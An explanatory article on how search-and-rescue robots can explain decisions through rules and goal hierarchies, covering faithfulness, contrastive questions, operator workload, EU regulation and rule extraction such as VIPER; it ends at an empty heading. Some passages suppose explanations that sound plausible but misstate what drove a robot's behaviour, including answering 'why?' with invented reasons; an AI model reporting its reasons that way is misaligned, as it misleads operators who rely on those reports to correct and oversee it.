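# Explaining robot decisions through rules and goal hierarchies in human–robot teams

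## What does it mean for a robot to explain a decision?

A robot that works with some independence must repeatedly decide what to do next. Its policy determines these decisions by mapping situations to actions, whether a programmer wrote the policy or the robot learned it in training. An explanation is an answer to a question about one of these decisions or about how the robot behaves in general. Explainable artificial intelligence, the field that studies such explanations, began with expert systems several decades ago and revived with modern machine learning.

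Much work in explainable AI concerns why programs classify data as they do, for example why a program labelled a picture as a spider. In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) distinguish this from explaining agents that pursue goals over time and have to account for themselves to lay users. Questions about a robot's decisions are usually about one step in a longer course of action, and the person asking may have to act on the answer.

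Suppose the operator of a rescue team stands outside a damaged building and directs two ground robots, G1 and G2, and a drone. G1 drives down a corridor, passes the open door of a room that nobody has searched, and returns to base. The operator wants to know why. An explanation based on rules might be that G1's battery is low and no casualty is in view, while one based on goals might be that G1 must recharge to finish the search. Both can be true at once. How hard each explanation is to produce, and how far the operator should believe it, depend on G1's type of controller.

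### What a person can read from a controller

If an engineer programmed G1 by hand, the reason for the turn is in the code, as a condition that was met and the action it triggered, though finding it may take an expert.

Sado and colleagues, by contrast, describe a planned controller as having two main parts: a world model that internally represents the surroundings and often the robot itself, and a planner that uses the model to work out how to reach the robot's goals. A person can read off the goal, the assumed state of the world and the remaining steps, as well as the rejected options if the system records them. It is harder to see why the planner chose one plan over another, since that can depend on whether it was minimising cost or time.

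A learned controller offers much less for explaining a decision. In reinforcement learning, a robot improves by trial, error and reward, and the result is often a neural network, which is a large collection of numbers. Sado and colleagues class model-free reinforcement learning as reactive, meaning that the robot responds to its present input, one action at a time, with no model of the world. An engineer can inspect the network's inputs and outputs, but won't find a sentence about batteries or casualties inside it.

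Many robots combine planning with learned behavior. A planner might choose which room G1 should visit while a learned routine steers it around the rubble. G1 would then have a recorded reason for going to that room but none for swerving.

### Predicates, rules and goals

The rule explanation of G1's return is built from predicates. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the situation, such as "the battery is low", that both the robot and the person can use. A rule set is a list of if-then statements over predicates that says when the robot takes which action; a decision tree is one way to arrange it. G1's might look like this, with the robot obeying the first line that applies:

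1. If a casualty is in view, stop and report the position.
2. If the battery is low and no casualty is in view, return to base.
3. If there is an unsearched room ahead, enter and search it.
4. Otherwise, drive on.

The goal explanation draws on a goal hierarchy, a tree with the robot's overall goal at the top, subgoals below it and single actions at the bottom:

- Search the building for casualties
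  - Search each room
    - Enter the room
    - Scan the room
  - Keep enough charge to continue
    - Return to base
    - Recharge

An action can be explained by starting at it in the tree and moving up through the goals it serves. For example, G1 returns to base to recharge, and it recharges so that it can continue searching. Some robot programs, such as BDI agents and behaviour trees, store goals or task order explicitly, but for a learned controller someone first has to extract rules from its behaviour.

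The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two senses of "why": "how come?" and "what for?". Miller (2017) presents this distinction to computer scientists in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that draws on more than 250 social science publications. A robot's rules mostly answer "how come?", and its goals answer "what for?". Miller considers a planner for a robotic search-and-rescue mission, whose goals would include searching, taking pictures, supplying first-aid packages and returning to refuel. He expects people to ask about goals more often there than with a program that sorts images. They will also ask why the robot took one action over another, which can require explaining how the planner compares options.

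Operators can read more into a predicate than the robot has established. "No casualty is in view" may mean only that G1's detector found no human shape in the current camera image, but an operator thinking about the room could take it to mean that nobody is in there, even though G1 never looked inside. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), which sorts the explanations people expect from robots, separates statements that only report something about the surroundings, such as "the corridor is blocked", from statements that also mention how the robot perceived it, such as "the laser scanner shows the corridor blocked". With the second kind, the operator at least knows which sensor might be wrong.

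### One decision or general behaviour

"G1 turned back because its battery was low and no casualty was in view" explains one decision. "G1 turns back whenever its battery is low, unless it can see a casualty" describes a general pattern. The explanation helps the operator decide what to do about the room G1 skipped, while the description helps the operator predict what G1 will do on the next floor. The description therefore adds to the operator's mental model, meaning the operator's beliefs about how the robot works and what it will do.

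Miller concentrates on explanations of particular events, which he calls everyday explanations, arguing that users lose trust when they cannot make sense of behaviour they have just observed. But he also reports the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people seek explanations to form a stable model for prediction and control. An operator who hears a reason for one decision will probably generalise from it, whether or not the designers intended that. The generalisation will be wrong if G1 turned back for a reason specific to that corridor.

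### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

Engineers can get explanations from a robot in two broad ways. They can build a controller that people can read, such as the four-line list above, so that the robot runs on the same rules the operator sees. Or they can leave the controller as it is and add something that produces an explanation afterwards, which the literature calls post-hoc explanation. As Sado and colleagues note, a post-hoc method can explain a decision without following the reasoning that led to it. This makes such methods portable from one robot to another, but it also means that the explanation may not match how the robot reached its decision.

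Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the robot's behaviour. Suppose G1 has a learned controller. In training, dark corridors nearly always led nowhere, so the controller now turns the robot round when the camera image darkens. This corridor is dark, and the battery also happens to be low. A separate explanation program checks the sensors and reports that the battery is low and no casualty is in view. The report is true and sounds sensible, but it is unfaithful because G1 would have turned back even with a full battery.

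On the counterfactual account of causation, which Miller traces from David Hume to David Lewis, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The low battery fails this test because G1 would have turned back with a full one. An operator who believed the report would fit a fresh battery and send G1 back, and it would skip the same room again. "It turned back because the corridor was dark" would make the robot look foolish but would be more useful.

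Miller similarly distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which says why a decision is good without necessarily describing the process that produced it. Explanations that cite goals can easily become justifications. If G1 has a planner with recharging among its subgoals, then "it must recharge to finish the search" describes a subgoal the controller used to make its decision. But if G1 has only a trained network, the same sentence may describe what the designers hoped the training would achieve.

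A controller that people can read removes much, but not all, of this difficulty. A readable rule may still depend on an unreadable predicate, since "a casualty is in view" can itself be the output of a neural network. A controller may also have too many rules for anyone to read during a mission. Miller argues that even a decision tree may need a second model, used only for explanation, that records things in terms a person can use and may only approximate the original. He also allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be preferable when the aim is to win a person's trust. This seems unlikely to hold for the rescue operator, who has to decide whether to send G2 into the room.

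### Why people expect reasons

The psychologist Bertram Malle's research on how people ordinarily explain behaviour underlies much of the thinking about robots. *Folk Theory of Mind* (2005) shows that people first sort behaviour into intentional and unintentional. For behaviour to count as intentional, the agent needs a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action will lead to it, an intention to act, the skill to do it, and awareness of doing it. People explain unintentional behaviour by causes and intentional behaviour mainly by reasons, which are the desires and beliefs the agent acted on. Across 20 behaviours, how intentional people rated each one predicted whether they explained it by causes or reasons, with a correlation of at least 0.90.

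If G1 had skidded past the door on loose plaster, the operator would have been content with a cause. But G1 drove past steadily and went home, which looks like a choice, so the operator wants a reason. The two explanations of G1's return fit this scheme fairly well. The goal plays the role that a desire would play in a human explanation, and the predicates play the role of beliefs.

People give reasons in about 80 percent of their explanations of intentional behaviour. In the rest, they cite either what enabled the action to succeed (she hit her free throws because she had practised) or the background from which the reasons arose (she invited him because she is friendly). "It learned to do that in simulation" is a background explanation. Engineers can nearly always give one for a learned controller, but operators are seldom asking for it.

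Malle also points out that reasons are subjective, so "she thought she was late" explains why a woman rushed off even if she had plenty of time. Similarly, if G1's battery gauge is broken, "the gauge read low" is a faithful explanation, while "the battery is low" is false. Malle adds that people usually mention a single reason and trust the listener to supply the others, which keeps explanations short. With a robot, however, the listener may supply a reason that the robot does not have.

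People seem to interpret a humanoid robot's behaviour much as they interpret a person's. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) gave 90 university students pictures and short descriptions of eight kitchen behaviours, such as mopping the floor or burning a cake. Some students saw a person and the others saw a humanoid robot. The two groups made similar judgements about how intentional the behaviour was and which explanations were plausible, although they differed systematically over goals and dispositions as explanations. Because the study used still pictures of a humanoid in a kitchen, its results may not apply to a tracked vehicle in a ruin.

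*People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) draws on more than 1,300 explanations that researchers collected of what a car did in 14 traffic scenarios. Participants rated explanations that referred to the car's purpose significantly better than counterfactual ones, and how purposeful an explanation seemed was the best predictor of how good and how trustworthy they found it. Whether a person or a machine was driving made no difference to the perceived purpose or quality. These ratings may not show which explanations help people, however. Sado and colleagues mention an experiment by Hase and Bansal in which the explanations that users thought were good were not the same as the ones that helped them.

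Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, conclude that robots should explain intentional actions in terms of beliefs and desires, and that algorithmic decision trees are better suited to engineers. Their objection applies to showing people the whole decision structure, not to stating a single rule in plain words. Their own experiment also gives some reason for caution about explaining robots through beliefs. They showed 155 people a video in which a man moved a ball while a Pepper robot was looking away, and 19 percent explained the robot's behaviour by its belief that the man was deceiving it, though robots arguably hold no such beliefs about other minds. "It must recharge to finish the search" invites a smaller mistake of the same type, because an operator could easily take it to mean that G1 remembers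 the room it skipped and will come back for it, which nothing in the four-line rule set makes it do.

### Why this and not that

Miller's most strongly emphasized finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. He calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative the questioner had in mind the "foil". *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives two reasons to take this seriously. People ask such questions when an event surprises them, so they already have a different outcome in mind. The answer is also easier to give and understand because it only has to cite the differences between the two cases. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, begins with such a question, asking why a self-driving car brakes hard for a merging vehicle when it could have slowed smoothly or kept its speed.

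Whether an explanation answers a question depends on the foil, the alternative the person asking has in mind. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. This explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either. G1's goal explanation has the same weakness. Recharging to finish the search explains why G1 went to base instead of waiting in the corridor, but not why it didn't search the room first, since that would also have helped to finish the search. The operator still needs to know that G1 didn't have enough charge left to search the room and then drive back to base.

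Van Bouwel and Weber, whose scheme Miller reports, hold that not every why-question has an implied foil, because people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity. For contrastive questions they distinguish three comparisons, all of which arise with a robot team. The operator may ask why G1 returned instead of searching the room, why G1 returned while G2 carried on, or why G1 returned now when it searched a similar room an hour ago. If G2 cannot see a casualty either, the answer to the second question leaves out "no casualty is in view" and cites only the difference in charge.

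People are good at inferring from tone and context which comparison a speaker means, but a machine mostly has to ask or guess. Falling back on "why did it return, as opposed to not returning?" does not help much, because a proper answer would have to list every cause. Miller also found that most systems built to handle contrastive questions gave one complete explanation for the fact and another for the foil, leaving the person to work out the difference.

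## Why do people who work with several robots need their reasons?

While G1 drives back to base, G2 is still searching the far end of the building and the drone is circling the roof. The operator can ask G1 why it turned round, but time spent on the answer leaves less for the other two machines.

The usual argument for transparency in teams is that members rely on each other's work, so each has to anticipate what the others will do. One person cannot anticipate several robots by watching them all, so the robots should show what they are doing and why. Most of this is hard to dispute, but the last step is the weakest because an operator can often coordinate with a robot without knowing its reasons.

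### Interdependence and common ground

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) gave an influential version of the argument in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They use "joint activity" to mean work in which what one party does depends on what another does. Such work requires common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and can rely on each other to share. Common ground decays unless they keep repairing it. The operator and G1 may start with the same floor plan and the same list of rooms, but once G1 passes the open door, the operator may believe that G1 has searched a room it never entered. That mistake becomes dangerous when someone later declares the floor clear.

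Several of the ten challenges concern what an agent lets others know. It must be predictable, accept direction, and make its status and intentions obvious. Two others call for restraint, because the agent must also help manage people's attention and limit the effort that coordination takes. A robot that explained every turn would make its intentions obvious, but it would distract people and make coordination more work.

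*AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) uses an invented rescue to illustrate when a robot should share information with its partner and when it should not. Two pairs, each a person and a robot, are searching separate areas when they hear of a third. Both people are busy, and each assumes the other will search it. One robot, which keeps a model of what the people are doing, sees that it will soon be free, offers to search the third area and tells its partner. Later it borrows equipment from the other robot without telling its partner, because it knows she already has a high workload. Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that teammates should share only necessary information, and that a good shared understanding reduces the need for explicit messages.

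How much the operator needs to know about G1 therefore depends on whose work it affects. If G2 is going to take over the skipped room, the operator has to know that the room is unsearched and whether what turned G1 back would also stop G2. If nobody else's work depends on that room for the next hour, the operator can learn the reason later.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned interdependence into a design method in *Coactive Design*. The designer breaks the work into small tasks, lists the capacities each task requires, and records who could supply each capacity and who could assist. Some dependencies are unavoidable, as when a robot cannot open a door. Others are optional, as when a robot can do a job alone but does it more reliably with help. Each dependency then yields requirements of three types:

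- Observability: the others can see the relevant parts of a teammate's status and of what it knows about the task and surroundings.
- Predictability: the others can rely on its actions when planning their own.
- Directability: the others can influence what it does, and it can influence them.

Suppose G1's detector often misses casualties under blankets, but the operator would spot them in the camera image. The operator must then be able to see the image, know that G1 will send it before driving on, and be able to hold G1 at the door while looking. These are all the requirements for this one dependency, and none of them involves reasons.

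People can sometimes predict what a robot will do without knowing its reasons. An operator who has learned G1's four-line rule set can often predict G1's actions without asking anything during the mission. Chakraborti and colleagues also suggest that robots can communicate an intention without a message by choosing behaviour that people expect.

Reasons become more valuable when the robot has done something unexpected, or when the operator wants to change what it does. Suppose again that G1 turns back because the corridor is dark. An operator who knows only that G1 will turn back there next time can send G2 instead, but needs the reason to see that a lamp might solve the problem.

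### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency*, sorted what a robot might show its operator into three levels. They built on the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is happening, understands it, and projects what will happen next. For G1 the levels might look like this:

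1. Current action and goal: "G1 is returning to base to recharge."
2. Reasoning: "It does not have enough charge to search the room and still get back."
3. Projected outcome and uncertainty: "It should reach base in four minutes, with a 10 percent chance of stopping on the way. The room will remain unsearched."

The goal explanation of G1's return belongs mostly to level 1, and the predicates in its rules belong to level 2. Neither supplies level 3. A planner can often derive a projection from the remaining steps of its plan, but the four-line rule set contains none, and an engineer would have to add one to a learned controller, perhaps by running simulations. The percentage also has to be accurate. If robots that report a 10 percent chance of stopping actually stop half the time, the operator would be better off without the number.

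An operator may need only one of the levels for a given decision, although the numbering suggests working through them in order. The last sentence of level 3 may be enough to decide whether G2 should take the room, while level 2 matters most for getting G1 past the obstacle. The model classifies information but does not establish that people work better with more of it, which experiments would have to test.

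### What an explanation costs

Human–robot interaction researchers, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, have a simple estimate of how many robots one person can look after, which they call fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator must spend with it to set it up for another such period. Then:

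robots per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each robot can safely work alone for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. While one robot works alone, the operator has time for 8 / 2 = 4 visits to other robots and can therefore manage 5 robots in all.

If reading an explanation adds a minute to every visit, the result falls to 8 / 3 + 1, or about 3.7, so in practice the operator can manage only 3 robots. To keep 5, the operator must fit four 3-minute visits into the time that each robot works alone, so the safe neglect time must rise to 12 minutes. Each extra minute per visit raises the required safe neglect time by one minute for each of the other robots in the team, so with 8 robots, one minute of reading would require 7 more minutes.

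This is close to the worst case, because it assumes the operator reads an explanation on every visit and gains nothing from it. Asking for a reason on one visit in four adds only 15 seconds to the average visit, so a neglect time of 9 minutes is enough for 5 robots. An explanation can also save time the operator would spend investigating. If the operator would otherwise replay video for a minute to find out why G1 turned back, a one-minute explanation adds no time overall.

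Explanations can also affect how long an operator is willing to leave a robot alone. An operator who finds G1 baffling may check on it every 4 minutes, although it can safely be left for 8, and can then manage only 3 robots. If learning G1's rules before the mission persuades the operator to wait the full 8 minutes, the operator can manage 5 again without any change to the robot. But a convincing, unfaithful explanation could persuade the operator to leave G1 for 12 minutes, which is longer than is safe.

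The formula assumes that the robots are identical and independent, that times are fixed, and that the operator needs no slack. Five visits of 2 minutes fill the whole 10-minute cycle, so if one visit overruns, or two robots need help at once, another robot has to wait while its performance declines. The operator may also need time to talk to paramedics or remember what each robot was doing. The formula also treats a delay that wastes battery the same as one that leaves a casualty under rubble. Finally, robots in a team affect each other, since G1 can block G2's corridor, or G2 can finish G1's work without the operator doing anything.

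### The British Army's eight-drone swarm

The British Army's recent trials are moving from one person controlling a few machines towards one person controlling a group. Defence Online (2025) reported a trial on Salisbury Plain in which one operator in a crewed vehicle controlled two uncrewed ground vehicles and a drone, the same mix as in the rescue team. The next step was a swarm, a group of robots that takes commands collectively. According to a minister's written answer reported by Forces News, the first phase of the project ended in April 2026 and the Army then received a test bed for further experiments. Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science and technology laboratory, says the Army has since experimented with the test bed's eight drones for eight weeks and plans more trials for 2026 to 2027.

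Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) describes a demonstration that one of the industry teams gave to journalists near Usk in Wales on 28 April. Operators directed the mission from a shipping container, notionally 80 km behind the front line, and from a vehicle unit closer to it. The company's land systems lead described the ambition as "one to many", with a single operator supervising multiple autonomous systems. In the demonstration, however, each of the eight drones had its own human pilot, which he said was a safety requirement that would not apply in a real operation.

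He also said that there should be no limit to the number of drones in a swarm. For the operator, that could only be true if individual drones rarely needed attention, because otherwise fan-out sets a limit. Commanding the swarm as a whole removes much of the need to attend to individual drones, but it also changes what the operator may need to ask. The answer to "Why did the swarm leave that side of the wood uncovered?" may not be in any single drone's record.

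Dstl's account does not give the number of operators per swarm, their workload or how long the drones could go unattended, so outsiders cannot calculate fan-out from it. Nor does it say whether operators could ask for reasons or whether the system gave them unprompted. Janes adds that much of the programme is classified. The trials are therefore good evidence that the Army is pursuing one-to-many supervision, but not evidence about whether explanations help with it. Explanations might matter most in decisions about lethal force, which Janes reports people will continue to make.

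### What the law requires

Manufacturers will soon have a legal duty to make some robots give something close to reasons. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, applies from 20 January 2027. Its section on ergonomics (Annex III, section 1.1.6, in the consolidated text of 29 May 2026) requires manufacturers, where relevant, to adapt certain machines to communicate their planned actions comprehensibly to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why".

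The duty concerns planned actions, whereas the operator is asking about something G1 has already done. It also covers only machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning on the job seems to qualify, and the hand-written four-line controller seems not to, although it would be the easiest to explain. It is less clear whether a network that the manufacturer trained and then froze before sale qualifies.

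The same section requires manufacturers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration, so a stream of reasons that the operator must watch all day would fit this requirement poorly. Another provision requires certain software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but only so that authorities can check compliance. Operators get no access to the data under this provision. The regulation also excludes machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, and aircraft to the extent that aviation rules already cover the relevant hazards. It could therefore cover G1 but not the drone above it.

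Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the people overseeing these systems to be able to understand their limits, notice malfunctions, avoid relying on them too readily, and override or stop them. Neither article requires a system to give a reason for every action.

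An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties in July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that only some provisions of the AI Act will apply directly to AI in machinery, and that the European Commission must transfer the relevant requirements into machinery law in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028. Robot manufacturers will therefore meet the substance of Articles 13 and 14 mainly through the machinery rules, in wording that the Commission has yet to settle.

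The right to overrule a robot is of limited use to someone who can't tell when to use it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that handing a decision to a person achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it, and that repeated requests for approval are also a burden. Reasons could supply some of the context, but the paper warns that a fluent reason can make people more willing to accept a recommendation even if it doesn't identify what produced the recommendation.

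### From "why?" to a checklist

The standard IEEE 7001-2021, from the engineering body of that name, gives more detail than the legislation. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, summarise its levels of transparency for end users:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency |
| 1 | General information on how the system works |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form |
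| 3 | Answers to "why?" questions about specific cases |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" questions |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation |

The standard has separate scales for the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For an operator with five robots, level 5 improves on level 3 only if adapting to the situation includes staying silent much of the time.

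Winikoff and colleagues argue that standards like this are too general to specify or assess explanations. A robot could reach level 3 by answering every "why?" with a plausible invention. Their scoresheet fits on part of a page and uses mostly tick boxes. It covers access to the code, training data and developers, information on how and how well the system works, the questions it can answer, and the concepts in its answers, such as goals or beliefs. It also records whether explanations come with a level of confidence, and whether the system generates them automatically. For G1, the demands in the law and the standard might become these checks:

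| Demand | Scoresheet entry | Check on G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communicate planned actions and why | Future-looking "will?" and "why?" questions | Stop G1 at a junction and ask what it will do next, and why |
| Let users interpret the output | Indication of confidence | See whether "no casualty in view" comes with the detector's confidence |
| Let users understand its limits | Information on how well the system works | Look for dark corridors among the documented limitations |
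| Answer "why?" questions | "Why?", "why not?" and contrastive questions | Ask why it returned instead of searching the room |

The most useful entry, "veracity", has no direct counterpart in those demands. It is close to faithfulness. The assessor marks the reliability of explanations as low or high and records what the developers did to ensure it. One way to test reliability is to find two situations in which the system behaves differently but its explanation cites only things that are the same in both. An assessor could send G1, with a low battery, down the same empty corridor once with the lights on and once with them off. If G1 carries on in the light but turns back in the dark and gives its low battery as the reason, the explanation has failed the test.

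Winikoff and colleagues filled in the scoresheet for six systems. They judged the explanations from a simulated search-and-rescue program for drones to be reliable because the program, written as a BDI agent, answered a range of questions automatically from logs of its own decisions. A planner for a coffee-fetching service robot also kept a reliable log, but its developers had to construct the explanations by hand, which would be little use to an operator during a mission. ChatGPT, asked to recommend activities for a city visit, answered many types of question, but the team found no information on any steps taken to make its explanations match its actual reasons. A taxi system that combined planning with learning needed different scoresheet answers for its different parts, and a G1 that combined the two would too.

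A buyer can also use the scoresheet as a specification, ticking what a robot must provide before anyone builds it. So far only Winikoff and colleagues have used it, so it is unclear whether two independent assessors would fill it in the same way. It has no entry for how long an explanation takes to read, so a buyer who wants one person to run five robots would have to add one.

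## How can a robot's behaviour be turned into readable rules?

Ticking "why?" on a scoresheet is easier than building the program that answers it. With the four-line controller, G1 could report which line applied. If G1 runs on thousands of lines of code or on a neural network, someone first has to produce a short list of rules.

Engineers can turn a robot's behaviour into readable rules in three main ways. They can log what the robot does and summarise the log when someone asks a question, fit a decision tree to the controller's behaviour, or train a decision tree from the start and use it to control the robot. Log summaries and fitted trees are post-hoc explanations, so they may not match the controller.

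### Answering questions from a log

Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah published the best-known method of summarising a log in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017). Because it works from the robot's observed behaviour, it makes little difference whether a person wrote the controller or the robot learned it. Applied to G1, it would go like this:

1. The programmer annotates the code, marking the functions that make G1 act and the variables that describe its situation.
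2. G1 runs, in simulation or for real, and the annotated code logs each state together with the action G1 took.
3. The operator asks "When do you return to base?", and the program matches the question to a stored template, "When do you [action]?".
4. The program finds every logged state in which G1 returned to base and separates these from the states in which it did something else.
5. It describes the states with predicates that the programmer wrote in advance, each paired with a phrase such as "my battery is low".
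6. It computes the shortest combination of predicates that covers all the states in which G1 returned and none of the others.
7. It puts the matching phrases into a sentence that begins "I return to base when".

The method handles three types of question. For "When do you return to base?", the program reports the conditions under which G1 takes that action. For "What do you do when your battery is low?", it finds the states that fit the description and reports what G1 did in them. For "Why didn't you search the room?", which is about a single decision, it compares G1's present state with similar states in which G1 would have searched, and reports the predicates that differ. This last question is contrastive, with searching the room as the foil, and the answer cites the difference, as Miller recommends. The program doesn't answer questions that fit none of the templates.

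Hayes and Shah demonstrated the method on hand-written logic for a robot that inspects parts, on a policy learned in a grid world and stored as a table, and on a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The method produced sentences for all three, even though the controllers were very different. Hayes and Shah present fault-finding by non-experts as one of the method's uses, but no people took part in the demonstrations, so they did not test whether a non-expert would find the fault.

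### From logged states to one sentence

The sixth step does most of the work. Suppose G1 has a learned controller and the programmer has supplied three predicates: L (the battery is low), V (a casualty is in view) and C (the corridor is clear). Three digits then describe any state, with 1 for true and 0 for false, in the order L, V, C. Of the eight possible states, G1 returns to base in only three:

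- 100: low battery, no casualty in view, corridor not clear
- 101: low battery, no casualty in view, corridor clear
- 110: low battery, casualty in view, corridor not clear

Hayes and Shah use the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas. It merges two states if they differ in exactly one digit, because that digit then makes no difference to the action. A dash marks the digit that has dropped out:

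- 100 and 101 differ only in C, so they merge into 10–, which means "L and not V".
- 100 and 110 differ only in V, so they merge into 1–0, which means "L and not C".
- 101 and 110 differ in two digits, so they cannot merge.

No further merging is possible. The algorithm then picks the fewest merged conditions that cover all three states. It needs both here, since only 10– covers 101 and only 1–0 covers 110. Joining them gives "(L and not V) or (L and not C)", and taking out the shared L gives:

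L and (not V or not C)

A minimised formula can still be put into words in more than one way. This one could become "I return to base when my battery is low and either no casualty is in view or the corridor is not clear." It could also become "I return to base when my battery is low, unless a casualty is in view and the corridor is clear", which is probably easier to follow.

The result also differs from the four-line rule set, under which G1 stops for any casualty. This learned controller drives away from a casualty if its battery is low and the corridor is blocked. An operator would want to know that, but would learn it from the sentence only by reading the "either … or" carefully.

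States missing from the log can change the rule. Suppose G1 was never in state 111, with a low battery, a casualty in view and a clear corridor. The algorithm lets an engineer mark such a state as "don't care", meaning that the formula may cover it or leave it out, whichever makes the formula shorter. All four states with a low battery then merge into 1––, and the sentence shrinks to "I return to base when my battery is low." This fits every logged decision, but for state 111 it is a guess. Treating 111 as a state in which G1 does not return would keep the longer sentence, but that would also be a guess, and only a test in that state could show which is right.

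The computation needed for minimisation rises quickly with the number of predicates. Each predicate can appear in a merged condition as true, as false or not at all, so n predicates allow 3^n possible conditions. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) reports that the worst-case computation grows in proportion to 3^n / ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. This formula gives about 26,000 units for 10 predicates and about 1.16 billion for 20, or 45,000 times as many. At a million units per second, a computer would need a small fraction of a second for 10 predicates and about 19 minutes for 20. These times are only illustrative because the formula ignores constant factors, but the growth is steep enough that a programmer cannot simply add every predicate that might be useful.

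In practice, programmers avoid the worst case by using fewer predicates for each question. Boggess and colleagues, who extend the approach to robot teams, use knowledge of the task to select the relevant predicates, and they report that answers take less than a second. But a predicate that the programmer leaves out to save time cannot appear in the answer, even if it was the real reason.

### Fitting a decision tree to the controller

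Hayes and Shah's program answers one question at a time, whereas a decision tree covers all the robot's decisions. Each inner node of the tree tests a predicate, and the results of these tests lead to a leaf, which gives an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which became the standard way to derive such a tree from a learned policy.

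VIPER starts with a trained neural network, the teacher. It runs the teacher, records the states and actions, and fits a decision tree to them. The tree will make some mistakes, and these can take the robot into states that the teacher would never have reached and the data doesn't cover. VIPER therefore runs the tree, labels each state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. After several rounds it keeps the best tree. This loop comes from an older method called DAgger.

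VIPER's own contribution is to give more weight to states where a mistake would lose more reward. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each state. VIPER measures a state's importance by the gap between the estimates for the best and worst actions. The gap might be 1 in an empty corridor, where G1 can correct a wrong turn, and 100 at the top of a stairwell, where driving on would end the mission. VIPER would then sample the stairwell state 100 times as often as the corridor state when fitting the tree.

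These weights depend on the reward the designers chose. If G1 lost no reward in training for leaving a casualty, VIPER would have no basis for giving that decision a high weight, however important it is to the operator.

Using VIPER, Bastani and colleagues obtained trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes that played perfectly on the video game Pong, a simplified version of it, and pole balancing. VIPER's trees could be a tenth the size of DAgger's. The researchers mainly wanted a computer to be able to verify the policy. For the simplified Pong, the verification program found a case in which the tree would lose, and they fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer. An operator outside a damaged building cannot read hundreds of nodes, even though a computer can check them. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also found that VIPER does not achieve the best possible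 trade-off between size and performance.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, shrank fitted trees of up to 1,024 leaves by removing the nodes that the policy visited least often. Some rarely visited nodes were crucial, so their program reruns the policy after each cut and rejects the cut if the reward falls too far. On one version of a lunar-landing task, a tree with 32 leaves earned 78 percent of the neural network's reward. However, rewards varied so much between runs that small differences between the pruned trees mean little.

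The trees did worse on the tasks most like controlling a robot's joints. Even before pruning, the tree for a simulated two-legged walker reached 46 percent of its teacher's reward, and the tree for a simulated running robot reached 56 percent. On another version of the landing task, the tree scored 233 and its teacher scored 149. A tree that outperforms its teacher must be acting differently, so it is a doubtful explanation of what the teacher does.

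Planned controllers allow firmer guarantees because the engineer has a model of the world. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shrinks a decision tree while keeping its performance within a margin, ε, that the user sets. In one example, a robot on a hillside must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10 percent chance of sliding it south instead. A tree that reproduces the computed controller exactly has 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that do not affect the result, such as those for places the robot never reaches, cuts the tree to 21 nodes with no loss of performance. Allowing the chance of success to fall by at most 0.001 cuts it to 5 nodes, which amount to "go up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down".

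The guarantee covers how well the tree performs from the starting point, provided the model is right. The tree's decisions can still differ from the original controller's, and the robot using the five-node tree takes a slightly riskier route. If the small tree drives the robot, it accurately describes what the robot will do. But an operator who reads the small tree while the original controller drives will be wrong about some decisions. With ε set to 0.01, the trees for nearly half of the benchmark problems shrank to a single node that names one action. Such a tree performs almost as well as possible, but it would tell an operator very little about why the original controller acted as it did.

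### Training the tree itself

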